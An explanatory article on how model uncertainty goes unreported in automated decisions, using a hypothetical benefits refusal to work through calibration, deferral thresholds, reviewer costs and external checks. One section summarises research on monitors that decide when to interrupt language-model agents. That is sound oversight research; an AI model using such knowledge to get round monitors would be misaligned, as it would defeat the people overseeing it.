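# Unacknowledged Model Uncertainty in Automated Decisions and Human Oversight

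## What it means for a model's uncertainty to go unacknowledged

Automated decision-making uses software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as who receives a benefit or which scan a specialist sees first. The software may be a statistical model, a language model or a short list of fixed rules. All of these make mistakes, and it is often uncertain whether a given output is wrong. That uncertainty goes unacknowledged when it does not reach the person or system that acts on the output.

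In a hypothetical case, Ana Reis, out of work since March, applies for a benefit open to people who earn less than 1,200 euros a month. The agency's software compares her name and date of birth with the tax register, finds a wage of 2,100 euros from a warehouse, and refuses the claim the same night. The wage belongs to another Ana Reis, born on the same day. The matching program scored the match at 0.96, but the refusal letter includes only the wage, not the score.

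UK law would treat this as an automated decision in the narrow sense. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reserves the term for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no meaningful human involvement. A wider definition suits the subject better. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes systems that run on predefined rules without any AI. It also advises organisations to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

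Uncertainty about an output is unacknowledged when the system does not represent it, or represents it as smaller than it is. Acknowledged uncertainty is represented and passed on to the person or system that acts on the output. Ana's case falls between the two because the program computed a score but left it in a log file, where it could not affect the decision. In practice, nobody acknowledged the doubt. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, an overview from a German research institute, sets out a scale on which a known lack of knowledge is followed by a lack of awareness and, at the far end, an inability to gain awareness.

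### Confidence scores and what they measure

The 0.96 is a confidence score, the probability a system assigns to its output being correct. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) defines the term more loosely, as a statistical measure of how certain or reliable a prediction is, and lists displaying such scores as a feature of good oversight. Whether a score deserves trust depends on two properties that people often confuse.

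Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove correct. If 960 of 1,000 matches with a score of 0.96 are correct, the score is calibrated at that level. A program is fully calibrated if P(correct | score = s) = s for every value of s. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, points out that nobody can evaluate a single uncertainty estimate on its own. Ana's refusal therefore doesn't show that the 0.96 was too high, since a calibrated program makes 40 such errors in every 1,000 matches with that score. Only a batch of matches with known outcomes could show that.

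Discrimination is how well a score ranks right outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Either property can be present without the other. Suppose the program gives all 1,000 matches a score of 0.96 because that is its overall success rate, an approach that *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) calls naive. The scores are calibrated, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores don't help the agency find the 40 errors. Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claimants have very common names, and that 64 of their matches are right, compared with 896 of the other 900. The total is still 960, so the scores pass a test of overall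 calibration, yet a claimant with a common name has a 36% chance of being wrongly matched when the score implies 4%. A system can therefore pass its calibration test and still leave much of its uncertainty unacknowledged. The opposite fault is also possible. A program that gave every right match 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 would rank them perfectly, but 0.98 would be far too high a score for the wrong matches.

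There are also two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) comes from chance in the outcome itself. For example, whether Ana finds work within six months depends partly on events that nobody could have predicted from her file. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. For example, a phone call would establish whether the warehouse wage is Ana's or somebody else's.

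A standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to compare several models that fit the data about equally well. If they all give a 50% chance, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half give 0% and half give 100%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic because it comes entirely from not knowing which model is right. In the usual formula, the entropy of the averaged prediction (a measure of how spread out it is) equals the average entropy of the individual predictions (the aleatoric part) plus the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model (the epistemic part). A classifier's ordinary confidence scores are the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers. These express aleatoric uncertainty, as *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) explains, and most kinds of model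 do not quantify how uncertain the probabilities themselves are.

The boundary between chance and lack of knowledge depends on the model in use. A coin toss is the stock example of chance, yet *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. For example, mix-ups between namesakes look like bad luck when the agency compares only names and birthdays, but most of them disappear when it adds a tax number.

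Researchers disagree about when epistemic uncertainty is large. *Position* (2025), a critique of the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, shows that when only two models remain possible and they contradict each other, epistemic uncertainty is maximal if defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain possible. A benefits agency probably only needs to ask whether anyone could have found out the answer before it sent its decision letter.

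### Known and unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) sorts a model's errors by the model's confidence, using terms from earlier work by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. Known unknowns are errors made with low confidence, while unknown unknowns, or more plainly "high-confidence errors", are made with high confidence.

Their illustration is a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training data are black, and all the cats are white or brown. The images also show noses, whiskers and eyes, but colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier can learn to use colour and ignore the rest. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence, because the image lies far on the cat side of the colour boundary, the only boundary the training data required.

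The model will misclassify every white dog in the same way. Lakkaraju and colleagues build on the observation that errors from a systematic gap in the training data tend to cluster in particular regions instead of scattering at random. This clustering distinguishes the white dogs from the 40 stray errors that a calibrated score already allows for. Within the cluster, the model's stated confidence may be 95% while its accuracy is zero, and if white dogs are rare, the overall figures barely change.

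The distinction matters because most safeguards start from the score. Deferral, also called the reject option, means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically, usually when the score falls below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, a match at 0.70 goes to a person. Ana's match at 0.96 does not, and neither does the white dog, which is one reason an unflagged error tends to do more harm than a flagged one. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy. If all 1,000 matches score 0.96, the agency can catch the 40 bad ones only by sending all 1,000 to its staff. Researchers who search for high-confidence errors have to pay for true labels from outside the model, because the scores provide so little help in finding those errors.

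A low confidence score helps only if it changes how the case is handled. The EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still proceed because nobody built a mechanism for handing the case to a person.

### How doubt goes missing

A model can understate its uncertainty under distribution shift, when the case in front of it differs from the cases its developers used to build it. Kläs gives the example of a system that its developers tested on German traffic signs and that someone then uses on American roads. The error rates from the German test may be sound, but they are not guaranteed to hold in the new setting. Conditions can also change where the system was tested. In 2017 alone, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs. In Ana's case, the developers may have tuned the matching program in a region with varied surnames before the agency extended it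 to one where a few surnames cover half the population. The 0.96 would then be a fair figure for the first region but not for Ana's.

Sometimes the model suits the case but the record is wrong. For example, a clerk types a 3 for an 8 in a date of birth, and the program compares the wrong date as exactly as it would the right one. Kläs explains why models often do not learn which records are unreliable. An image's low resolution does not help a model decide what the image shows, so many training methods discard that information, even though it would help estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. The more training narrows a model to its task, the more of this information the model may lose.

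Uncertainty can also come from the form of the model, and the model's score does not cover it. Suppose the register holds yearly wages and the agency's software divides them by twelve. A woman who earned 18,000 euros between January and March, and nothing since, appears to earn 1,500 a month all year. The refusal is wrong even if the match is correct, the record is accurate and the score is close to 1. The program assumes steady earnings when it computes the score, so the score is no evidence that her earnings were steady. More data of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) lists the choice of model as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside the training data, the fitted parameters and new inputs. Fraunhofer describes this kind of uncertainty as hidden and names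 too high a level of abstraction as one cause.

Other systems never compute uncertainty at all. The rule "If the registered wage exceeds 1,200 euros, refuse" is a complete decision procedure that involves no probability. It treats a wage of 1,201 euros the same as one of 9,000, and a wage from an unreliable record match the same as one from Ana's own payslip. Some machine-learning methods, such as support vector machines, also produce no uncertainty estimate of their own. A bare "refuse" means only that uncertainty wasn't measured, but it is easy to mistake for certainty. The wage rule may copy the law faithfully, in which case all the uncertainty lies in the facts that go into it.

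The remaining way uncertainty goes unacknowledged is organisational, and it can occur even when the technology works correctly. The data-matching office knows that a match on name and birthday needs confirming, and says so in its cover note. The benefits office imports only one column from the file, headed "income found". The letter then goes out without the caveat, although no one decided to remove it and each office can honestly say that it did its job. Recalibrating the model would not restore the caveat, because the import script dropped it.

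A duty to pass the caveat along might help. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and propose a record with minimum fields at each stage and an entry for every handoff between software agents. The US Congress's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* contains an older, more modest version of this duty. It requires agencies that exchange records for matching to include in their written agreement any assessments of how accurate those records are. The caveat then appears in the agreement between the agencies, but it may still not reach the person who handles the claim.

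### People and external checks

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The definition doesn't specify at what stage that person is involved. A reviewer, meaning anyone who approves, monitors or can overturn an automated decision, can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the system as it runs and step in when something looks wrong, or look at totals and samples afterwards. The common labels only partly match these three positions. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches, and *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces how such terms developed. Human-in-the-loop usually means approving decisions case by case and human-on-the-loop means monitoring, while human-in-command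 has more to do with the power to decide whether and how to use the system.

How much of a model's uncertainty people can detect depends on their role. A clerk who approves the decision to refuse Ana can ask for her payslips if there is time, but can't learn the system's error rate from one case. The clerk may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and look less hard for evidence against it. Someone who monitors thousands of decisions depends on alarms, and an alarm based on confidence scores won't flag errors that have high scores. The EDPS wants operators in this role to have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, but this authority is useful only if something alerts them to a problem.

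A reviewer who examines decisions after they are made is too late to help Ana, but is best placed to notice poor calibration, which can be seen only across many outcomes. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10%, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Even then, the logs contain only what the system recorded, so the reviewer cannot tell from a count of 4,000 refusals how many were wrong.

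That requires an external check, which compares an output with a source that the model did not produce, such as a record, a measurement, a test run or the person concerned. The 1988 Act provides a good model. Under its original terms, no agency may cut, stop or finally deny a federal benefit because of a computer match until an officer or employee has independently verified the information. Where relevant, that means confirming the amount of the income, whether the person had access to it, and when. The agency must also notify the person of its findings and allow at least 30 days to contest them, unless public health or safety is at risk. Any of those steps would probably have saved Ana's claim. Staff instructions from the SSA (1997), the agency that runs Social Security in the United States, allow staff to skip verification when the agency's Data Integrity Board has determined, among other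 things, that the information is limited to identification and the amount of benefits paid under a federal programme.

Theory helps explain why a check of this sort can succeed where a larger model would not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a single hidden fact, with two equally likely values, fully determines the outcome, so none of the doubt is due to chance. More data from the setting where the model operates never reduces the doubt, because none of that data bears on the hidden fact, but one observation obtained by a different route removes the doubt entirely. Similarly, another ten million rows of the tax register would leave the agency just as unsure which Ana Reis worked at the warehouse, but it could find out in a minute by asking the warehouse.

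A check is more useful the more independent it is of the model, meaning that the two tend to fail on different cases. If 4% of matches are wrong and a call to the employer misses one in ten of those, the agency is left with errors in 0.4% of matches. If the agency instead consults a housing office that copied its wage data from the tax register, it finds the same errors there, so the error rate stays at 4% and a wrongly matched person like Ana has two official records against her.

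## Decision theory: why an unflagged error costs more

When a benefits agency's software produces an answer to a claim, the agency can act on it or pass the claim to a clerk. Acting on the answer costs nothing unless it is wrong. A review costs the clerk's time in every case, including the many in which the software was right. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review, and assume for now that clerks always find the truth. Acting on the answer then has an expected cost of pL, so the agency should decide automatically only when

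pL < c, or equivalently p < c/L.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who described the optimal trade-off between errors and rejected cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only which side of the threshold they fall on. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, it is enough to know that an answer is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A model's error probabilities can therefore be quite inaccurate without harm, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

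*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule as an instruction for language models taking a test. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when q is above t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method for training models to follow such an instruction failed to produce different behaviour at different values of t, and proposes a replacement.

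### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the agency has 10,000 claims to decide. A wrong decision carries a loss of 100 and a review a loss of 5, in any unit, so the threshold for review is a 5% chance of error. The software is wrong 1% of the time in 9,000 ordinary claims and 30% of the time in the other 1,000, which come from people with common names. On average, it makes 90 errors among the ordinary claims and 300 among the common-name claims.

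If the software scores both groups correctly, the ordinary claims go through automatically and their errors cost 9,000. The common-name claims go to clerks, who correct every error and whose time costs 5,000, for a total of 14,000. If the software instead gives the common-name claims an error probability of 1% as well, nothing goes to the clerks, all 390 errors stand, and the loss is 39,000. The software makes the same errors either way, so the extra 25,000 comes entirely from the incorrect score.

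Understating the error probability never improves the agency's decisions. If the true probability is below 5%, understating it changes nothing, because the claim was going through automatically anyway. If the true probability is above 5%, understating it may cancel a review that was worth more than it cost. The loss from cancelling it is pL − c, which is 25 for each common-name claim and grows with the true error rate, up to 95 for a claim the software is certain to get wrong. Overstating the error probability costs at most 5 per claim, the price of a needless review. This asymmetry is the main argument that an unflagged error does more damage than a flagged one, but it holds per claim, and needless reviews can be far more numerous.

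An accurate average doesn't prevent this loss. If the software reported the overall error rate of 3.9% for every claim, which is below the threshold, the agency would still review nothing and lose 39,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves more generally that whatever weights go into an average score, one system can beat another on the average and do worse on the part that matters most.

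As a remedy, it proposes setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error and testing each limit on enough cases to support it. By its formula, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5% requires at least log 0.05 / log 0.95, or 59, cases, all of them correct. A sample of 59 common-name claims would contain about 18 errors, so the agency would discover the problem almost at once. If the agency instead drew 59 claims from all 10,000, only about six would have common names, and it would probably find two or three errors and see little reason to worry.

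Chow's rule assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they are not, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and suggests setting a separate threshold for each output class instead. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) illustrate the cost of wrong probabilities with a model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which is dangerous for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. Chow's rule cost 0.416 per day with a well-calibrated model and 1.478 with a deliberately overconfident one. Re-estimating the error risk from days with known outcomes reduced the latter to 0.566. The costs were illustrative and the reviewers simulated, so the direction of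 the result is more informative than its size.

### Scores far from the training data

One reason a model might put a 30% risk at 1% is the way classifiers produce their scores. Most classifiers learn a boundary between the possible answers and treat a case as more certain the further it lies from that boundary. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) explain in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that this is reasonable where there are many training cases, because the boundary there runs through the area where the classes overlap and cases close to it really are doubtful. In a region with no training cases, the boundary's position depends on the form of the model instead of the data, so the distance to it is, in their words, "fairly meaningless". The white dog that a colour-based classifier labels as a cat lies in such a region.

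Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered this problem while predicting which IBM employees would resign. If the data contain only one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar, any prediction for that employee rests on the model's assumptions. Their solution is to send such rare combinations to a person every time, whatever the score. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two grounds for referral: ambiguity rejection, for cases where the classes overlap, and novelty rejection, for cases with little or no training data. A confidence threshold catches ambiguous cases, but novel cases can easily score above it.

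Neural networks built from ReLU units, a common family, are almost certain to give high-confidence predictions on inputs far enough from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a fixed linear formula in each. An input moved away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the gap between the class scores keeps growing with distance, and confidence approaches 100%. The proof holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights, and Hein and colleagues note that a reject option will not catch these inputs.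 The theorem needs an unbounded space, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have limits, but in experiments they also found high confidence on images unrelated to the training data.

More capable models have not removed the problem. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained classifiers on 50 aircraft variants and tested them on 50 others. Such a classifier has to divide all its probability among the variants it was trained on, even when none of them fits. Of the unfamiliar aircraft that received at least 90% confidence, a classifier built on an older image encoder accepted 48.4% as known variants. A classifier with a stronger encoder accepted 86.9%, although it was also much better at recognising the variants it was trained on.

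Yu and colleagues found the same with rivers. They applied the Columbia River model to ten other stations without retraining it, and its error rate ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. Chow's rule, which uses the model's own confidence, referred only 8.2% to 35.6% of days for review. A separate gate instead measured how far each day's conditions were from the training data, and it flagged every day at every station. Reviewing every day gave the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations, assuming perfect reviewers. The gate could not identify the days when the model was most likely to be wrong, so it served as a warning that the model was unsuitable for those stations.

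Varshney and Alemzadeh connect this to the distinction between risk and epistemic uncertainty. With risk, the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, so pL is a number. With epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown too, so Chow's rule lacks a reliable input. One solution is to give an interval for the probability. Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, observes that a medical tool's output of 31% means something quite different if the plausible range is 5% to 95% than if it is 29% to 33%.

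If the agency knows only that a claim's error probability lies between 1% and 40%, deciding automatically could waste up to 40 − 5 = 35, while a review could waste at most 5 − 1 = 4. An agency that wants to limit its largest possible regret should therefore send the claim to a clerk. Varshney and Alemzadeh include this kind of calculation among their safety reserves, by analogy with the margin an engineer adds to the strength of a beam.

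### Reviewers who miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that the clerks catch every error they see. Suppose instead that they catch 60%, though only experiments with reviewers can measure the real rate. They then miss 120 of the 300 errors among the common-name claims, and the flagged loss rises from 14,000 to 26,000. The flag still saves 13,000, down from 25,000. The threshold for review also rises, because a review now has an expected benefit of 0.6pL and is worthwhile only when p is above 8.3%.

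*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the condition in a form that also covers reviewers who introduce errors of their own. If q is the probability that the output is right and r is the probability that the decision is wrong after review, then review has the lower expected cost only if q < 1 − r − c/L. For the common-name claims, q is 0.70, so review lowers the expected cost if r is below 0.25. For the ordinary claims, q is 0.99, and even a reviewer who is never wrong costs 5 to prevent an expected loss of 1. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find the highest price at which referring ambiguous cases still lowers the total cost. With clerks who catch 60% of errors, that price is 18 for a common-name claim.

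A clerk who ignores the software's answer and decides afresh can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. Yu and colleagues show that referring cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. The model was right on about 93% of the Columbia River days that their method referred. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. A clerk who is right nine times in ten would help with the common-name claims but make ten times as many mistakes as the software on the ordinary ones.

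These figures make it possible to test the common claim that taking people out of the process raises the stakes.

| Policy | Errors left | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 390 | 39,000 | 0 | 39,000 |
| Clerks review flagged claims and catch all errors | 90 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| Clerks review flagged claims and catch 60% | 210 | 21,000 | 5,000 | 26,000 |
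| Clerks review every claim and catch 60% | 156 | 15,600 | 50,000 | 65,600 |
| Clerks review every claim and catch all errors | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Reviewing every claim leaves far fewer errors than full automation does, but it costs more in total, even with clerks who catch every error. At a 60% catch rate, review prevents 234 errors at a cost of 50,000, so it saves money only if an error costs more than about 214. The claim is therefore right about errors but wrong about total cost at these prices, and an agency would save money by removing its clerks from routine approval.

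The value of keeping the clerks depends on whether the flag works. If it does, removing them costs the agency 13,000. If the software flags nothing and the clerks see only flagged claims, removing them costs nothing, because they had no claims to review. Having clerks review 1,000 claims at random would not make up for a missing flag. They would see about 39 errors and catch 23, while the same effort spent on flagged claims catches 180. A working flag also weakens the argument for reviewing everything, because full review would add only the ordinary claims, which is worthwhile once an error costs more than about 833. An agency that can't trust its software's scores therefore has reason to review every case at a much lower cost per error than an agency that can.

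### Irreversible, fast and repeated errors

An expected cost treats all errors as interchangeable, but some aren't. The agency can reverse one wrong refusal within a month and pay what it owes, while another may lead to an eviction that no later payment undoes. If a wrong decision costs 1,000 instead of 100, reviewing everything becomes the cheapest option. At the 60% catch rate, it costs 206,000, compared with 215,000 for reviewing flagged claims and 390,000 for full automation.

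The cost of an error also depends on who assesses it. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of loans for solar panels in rural India, where the applicant, the lender and society would each value the same decision differently. Suppose the agency counts only the 10 it spends on handling an appeal and ignores the claimant's loss. Its threshold becomes 50%, and all 1,000 common-name claims go through automatically even though the software correctly reports their 30% error rate.

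The faster a system makes decisions, the more errors accumulate before anyone notices. Suppose the first complaints reveal the problem after a week. By then, a clerk who decides 50 claims a day has made 250 decisions, about 10 of them wrong if the clerk errs as often as the software, while the software has finished all 10,000. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that passing a case to a person works only when there is enough time, and that a system working in milliseconds needs something more like a dead man's switch, which brings a train to a safe stop.

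The most serious omission concerns errors that share a cause. Suppose the software has an independent 30% chance of being wrong about each of the 1,000 common-name claims. The number of errors will almost always fall between about 270 and 330. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that one faulty assumption makes the software wrong about all 1,000 claims, and a 70% chance that it is right about all of them. The expected number of errors is still 300 and the expected cost is still 30,000, so Chow's rule gives the same answer in both cases. But the agency now faces a 30% chance of losing 100,000 at once. If it has enough staff to correct 300 wrong refusals but not 1,000, the expected cost understates the real damage.

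A shared cause also makes the flag more valuable. When errors are independent, a clerk has to open every flagged claim to find the wrong ones, but when a single assumption may be faulty, one claim is enough to reveal whether all the others are wrong. The agency can then save an expected 30,000 by paying for a few reviews. Without a flag, nobody has a reason to open that claim. The risk of shared errors is also a better argument for keeping people than any in the table. The same software will refuse a wrongly refused claimant again, whereas a hundred clerks working separately will mostly make different mistakes unless they share a bad instruction, so a claimant whom one clerk wrongly refuses may do better with the next.

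Common causes also make tests of a system look stronger than they are. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* warns against counting pages from one bank statement, or invoices from one supplier's template, as independent trials. The 59 error-free claims that would reassure the agency about its common-name cases would be much weaker evidence if they all came from the same town.

### When the risk is equal but a review is not equally useful

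A 60% catch rate may mean that the clerks miss two errors in five at random. It may also mean that they catch every error in 600 of the common-name claims, where a call to the employer settles the matter, and none in the other 400, where the employer has gone out of business. In the second case, the software correctly gives all 1,000 claims the same 30% error probability, but reviewing the 400 wastes 5 per claim. An agency that could tell the two groups apart would save 2,000 and reduce its loss to 24,000.

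*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is optimal to hand a case from one model to a more expensive one when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of using it. The first model's confidence is enough to make this decision if the second model is equally reliable on every case. Relying on confidence alone can fail when the second model is a specialist that does well on only some cases, when the recorded answers are unreliable, or when the cases differ from those in training.

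Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters for the oversight of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. A common safeguard estimates the probability that the agent will fail and calls for help when that probability crosses a threshold. Zhang and colleagues argue that this probability describes only what happens if the agent continues, whereas the decision to intervene depends on the difference between the expected results of intervening and continuing. Two situations with the same risk of failure can differ completely in that respect, because a stronger model may still be able to rescue the task in one, while nothing can rescue it in the other and the best choice is to quit.

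Ordinary logs contain only the result of what the agent did, so researchers can't use them to compare the agent's options. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed agents to a chosen point in a task and ran each option from there: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. This let them compute a monitoring policy's regret, which is how far its choice fell short of the best available one. In ALFWorld, a simulated environment for testing agents, a monitor trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.51. Regret fell to 0.09 when they trained the monitor to predict the value of intervening instead, with the same inputs, type of model and decision procedure.

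Better calibration would not have achieved this. Among situations with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of situation were mixed throughout the scale. Recalibration changes the scores but not the order of the cases. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated a confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed at 0.318.

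In a further test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, the policy based on failure scores handed over 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37%. A policy trained on the results of intervening handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was the same model checking its work and answering again. Regret fell by 0.029 on mathematics problems and by 0.019 on questions that require combining facts, and the second result is compatible with no improvement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the self-check with the correct answer, the gain on the mathematics problems rose to 0.127, which suggests that the self-check had been too weak for its timing to matter. The gain on the other questions hardly changed. The strong results come mainly from one simulated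 environment, with small language models as agents and, in the main comparison, a perfect expert available to help. They still show that an accurate warning can be a poor guide to action. For the benefits agency, an accurate error probability is a large improvement on a false one, but it should come with some indication of whether a clerk could find the answer.

### An external check on every claim

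An external check can work without the score. Suppose the agency compares every output with a separate payroll database at 0.5 per claim, or 5,000 in total, and the comparison catches 80% of all errors. The remaining 78 errors cost 7,800, for a total of 12,800. That is less than the 14,000 the agency loses with perfect flags and perfect clerks, because the check is cheap enough to use on ordinary claims as well, where a clerk's review costs more than it saves.

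The result depends heavily on which errors the check catches. Suppose it catches 80% of the errors among ordinary claims but only 10% among common-name claims, perhaps because the payroll database also identifies people by name and birthday. It then stops 72 errors in ordinary claims and 30 in common-name claims, or 102 out of 390, and the total is 33,800. The agency has spent the same amount and gained about a fifth as much. If it tested the check mainly on ordinary claims, it would believe it was catching four errors in five. How independent real checks are of the models they check is an empirical question.

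Both totals assume that the check never raises a false alarm and that correcting an error is free. Suppose the evenly effective check wrongly flags 2% of the 9,610 correct outputs, producing 192 false alarms along with 312 true ones. If a clerk resolves each alarm at a cost of 5, the total rises from 12,800 to about 15,300, and the check is still worthwhile. But if the software reverses every decision that fails the check, it makes 192 correct decisions wrong, and the total rises to about 32,000. With automatic reversal, the check does as much harm as good at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

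The same assumptions overstate the clerks' accuracy because they leave out correct decisions that clerks might overturn. The software decided 700 of the 1,000 flagged claims correctly. If clerks who catch 60% of the errors also overturn 5% of the correct decisions, they create 35 new errors, and the loss on flagged claims rises from 26,000 to 29,500.

### The costs of acknowledged doubt

A missed referral costs the agency 25. A needless one costs only 4, after allowing for the small risk in an ordinary claim, but there are nine times as many ordinary claims as common-name claims. If the software flagged every claim, the total cost would be 50,000 even with perfect clerks, compared with 39,000 with no flags at all. The agency breaks even at 6,250 needless referrals with perfect clerks and at about 2,950 with clerks who catch 60%. Below these levels, even a quite imprecise flag is worth having.

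In Yu and colleagues' tests, one hand-built referral method passed 93.2% of the model's errors to a reviewer, more than any other method they tried, but it sent 74.8% of all days for review to do so. It cost 1.244 per day, while a fully automatic policy that leaned towards predicting warm water cost 0.596. In the aircraft tests, Chen and colleagues' method accepted only 7.1% of the confident unknowns, but it also rejected 69.8% of the aircraft it had been trained on, compared with 47.5% for the ordinary confidence threshold.

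Referral also takes time. If the agency's clerks can review 50 claims a day, the 1,000 common-name claims take 20 working days, and most of those claimants would have received a correct decision on the first night. When clerks catch 60% of errors, the flag saves an average of 13 per flagged claim, so if the wait costs a claimant more than 13, sending the decisions out without review would have been better.

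People also learn to disregard warnings that are usually false. Gray recounts the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster in England, after which two people needed leg amputations. Its cautious safety system had stopped the ride without cause so often that the operators believed it was "crying wolf" and overrode it. A rare, well-founded warning can also fail if the person who receives it isn't ready. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged and left control to two pilots who weren't used to flying the aircraft by hand at that altitude. They stalled it, and everyone on board died. Under Chow's rule, handing over control was correct, but the pilots were far more likely to make an error than the rule assumes.

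Unreported uncertainty can harm the people the model has the least data on. Gray describes what Goodman and Flaxman called uncertainty bias: a cautious lending system is less likely to approve applicants from a minority group on which it has little data, even if the data themselves are unbiased. The system computes a range for the applicant's chance of repaying and refuses the loan if the lower end falls below its threshold. The decision takes the uncertainty into account but doesn't report it, so the applicant learns only of the refusal, and the lender never finds out that a few more facts might have changed it.

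## Laboratory tests of whether models know when they are wrong

A flag based on confidence scores saves the benefits agency money only if the scores are lower where errors are more common. Researchers test this by running a model on cases with known answers and comparing its scores with whether it was right. For example, the agency's staff might check ten of the matching program's record matches by hand and compare what they find with the program's scores.

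| Match | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right |
| 2 | 0.96 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.94 | right |
| 4 | 0.92 | right |
| 5 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.78 | right |
| 7 | 0.74 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.70 | right |
| 9 | 0.66 | right |
| 10 | 0.62 | wrong |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers group predictions with similar scores, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

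ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |share right in group g − average score in group g|.

The five highest-scoring matches have an average score of 0.94, but only three are right, so the gap between average score and accuracy is 0.34. The five lowest have an average of 0.70, and three are right, so the gap is 0.10. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, (0.34 + 0.10)/2 = 0.22. The AUROC measures discrimination by comparing each right match with each wrong one. The right match has the higher score in 14 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.58.

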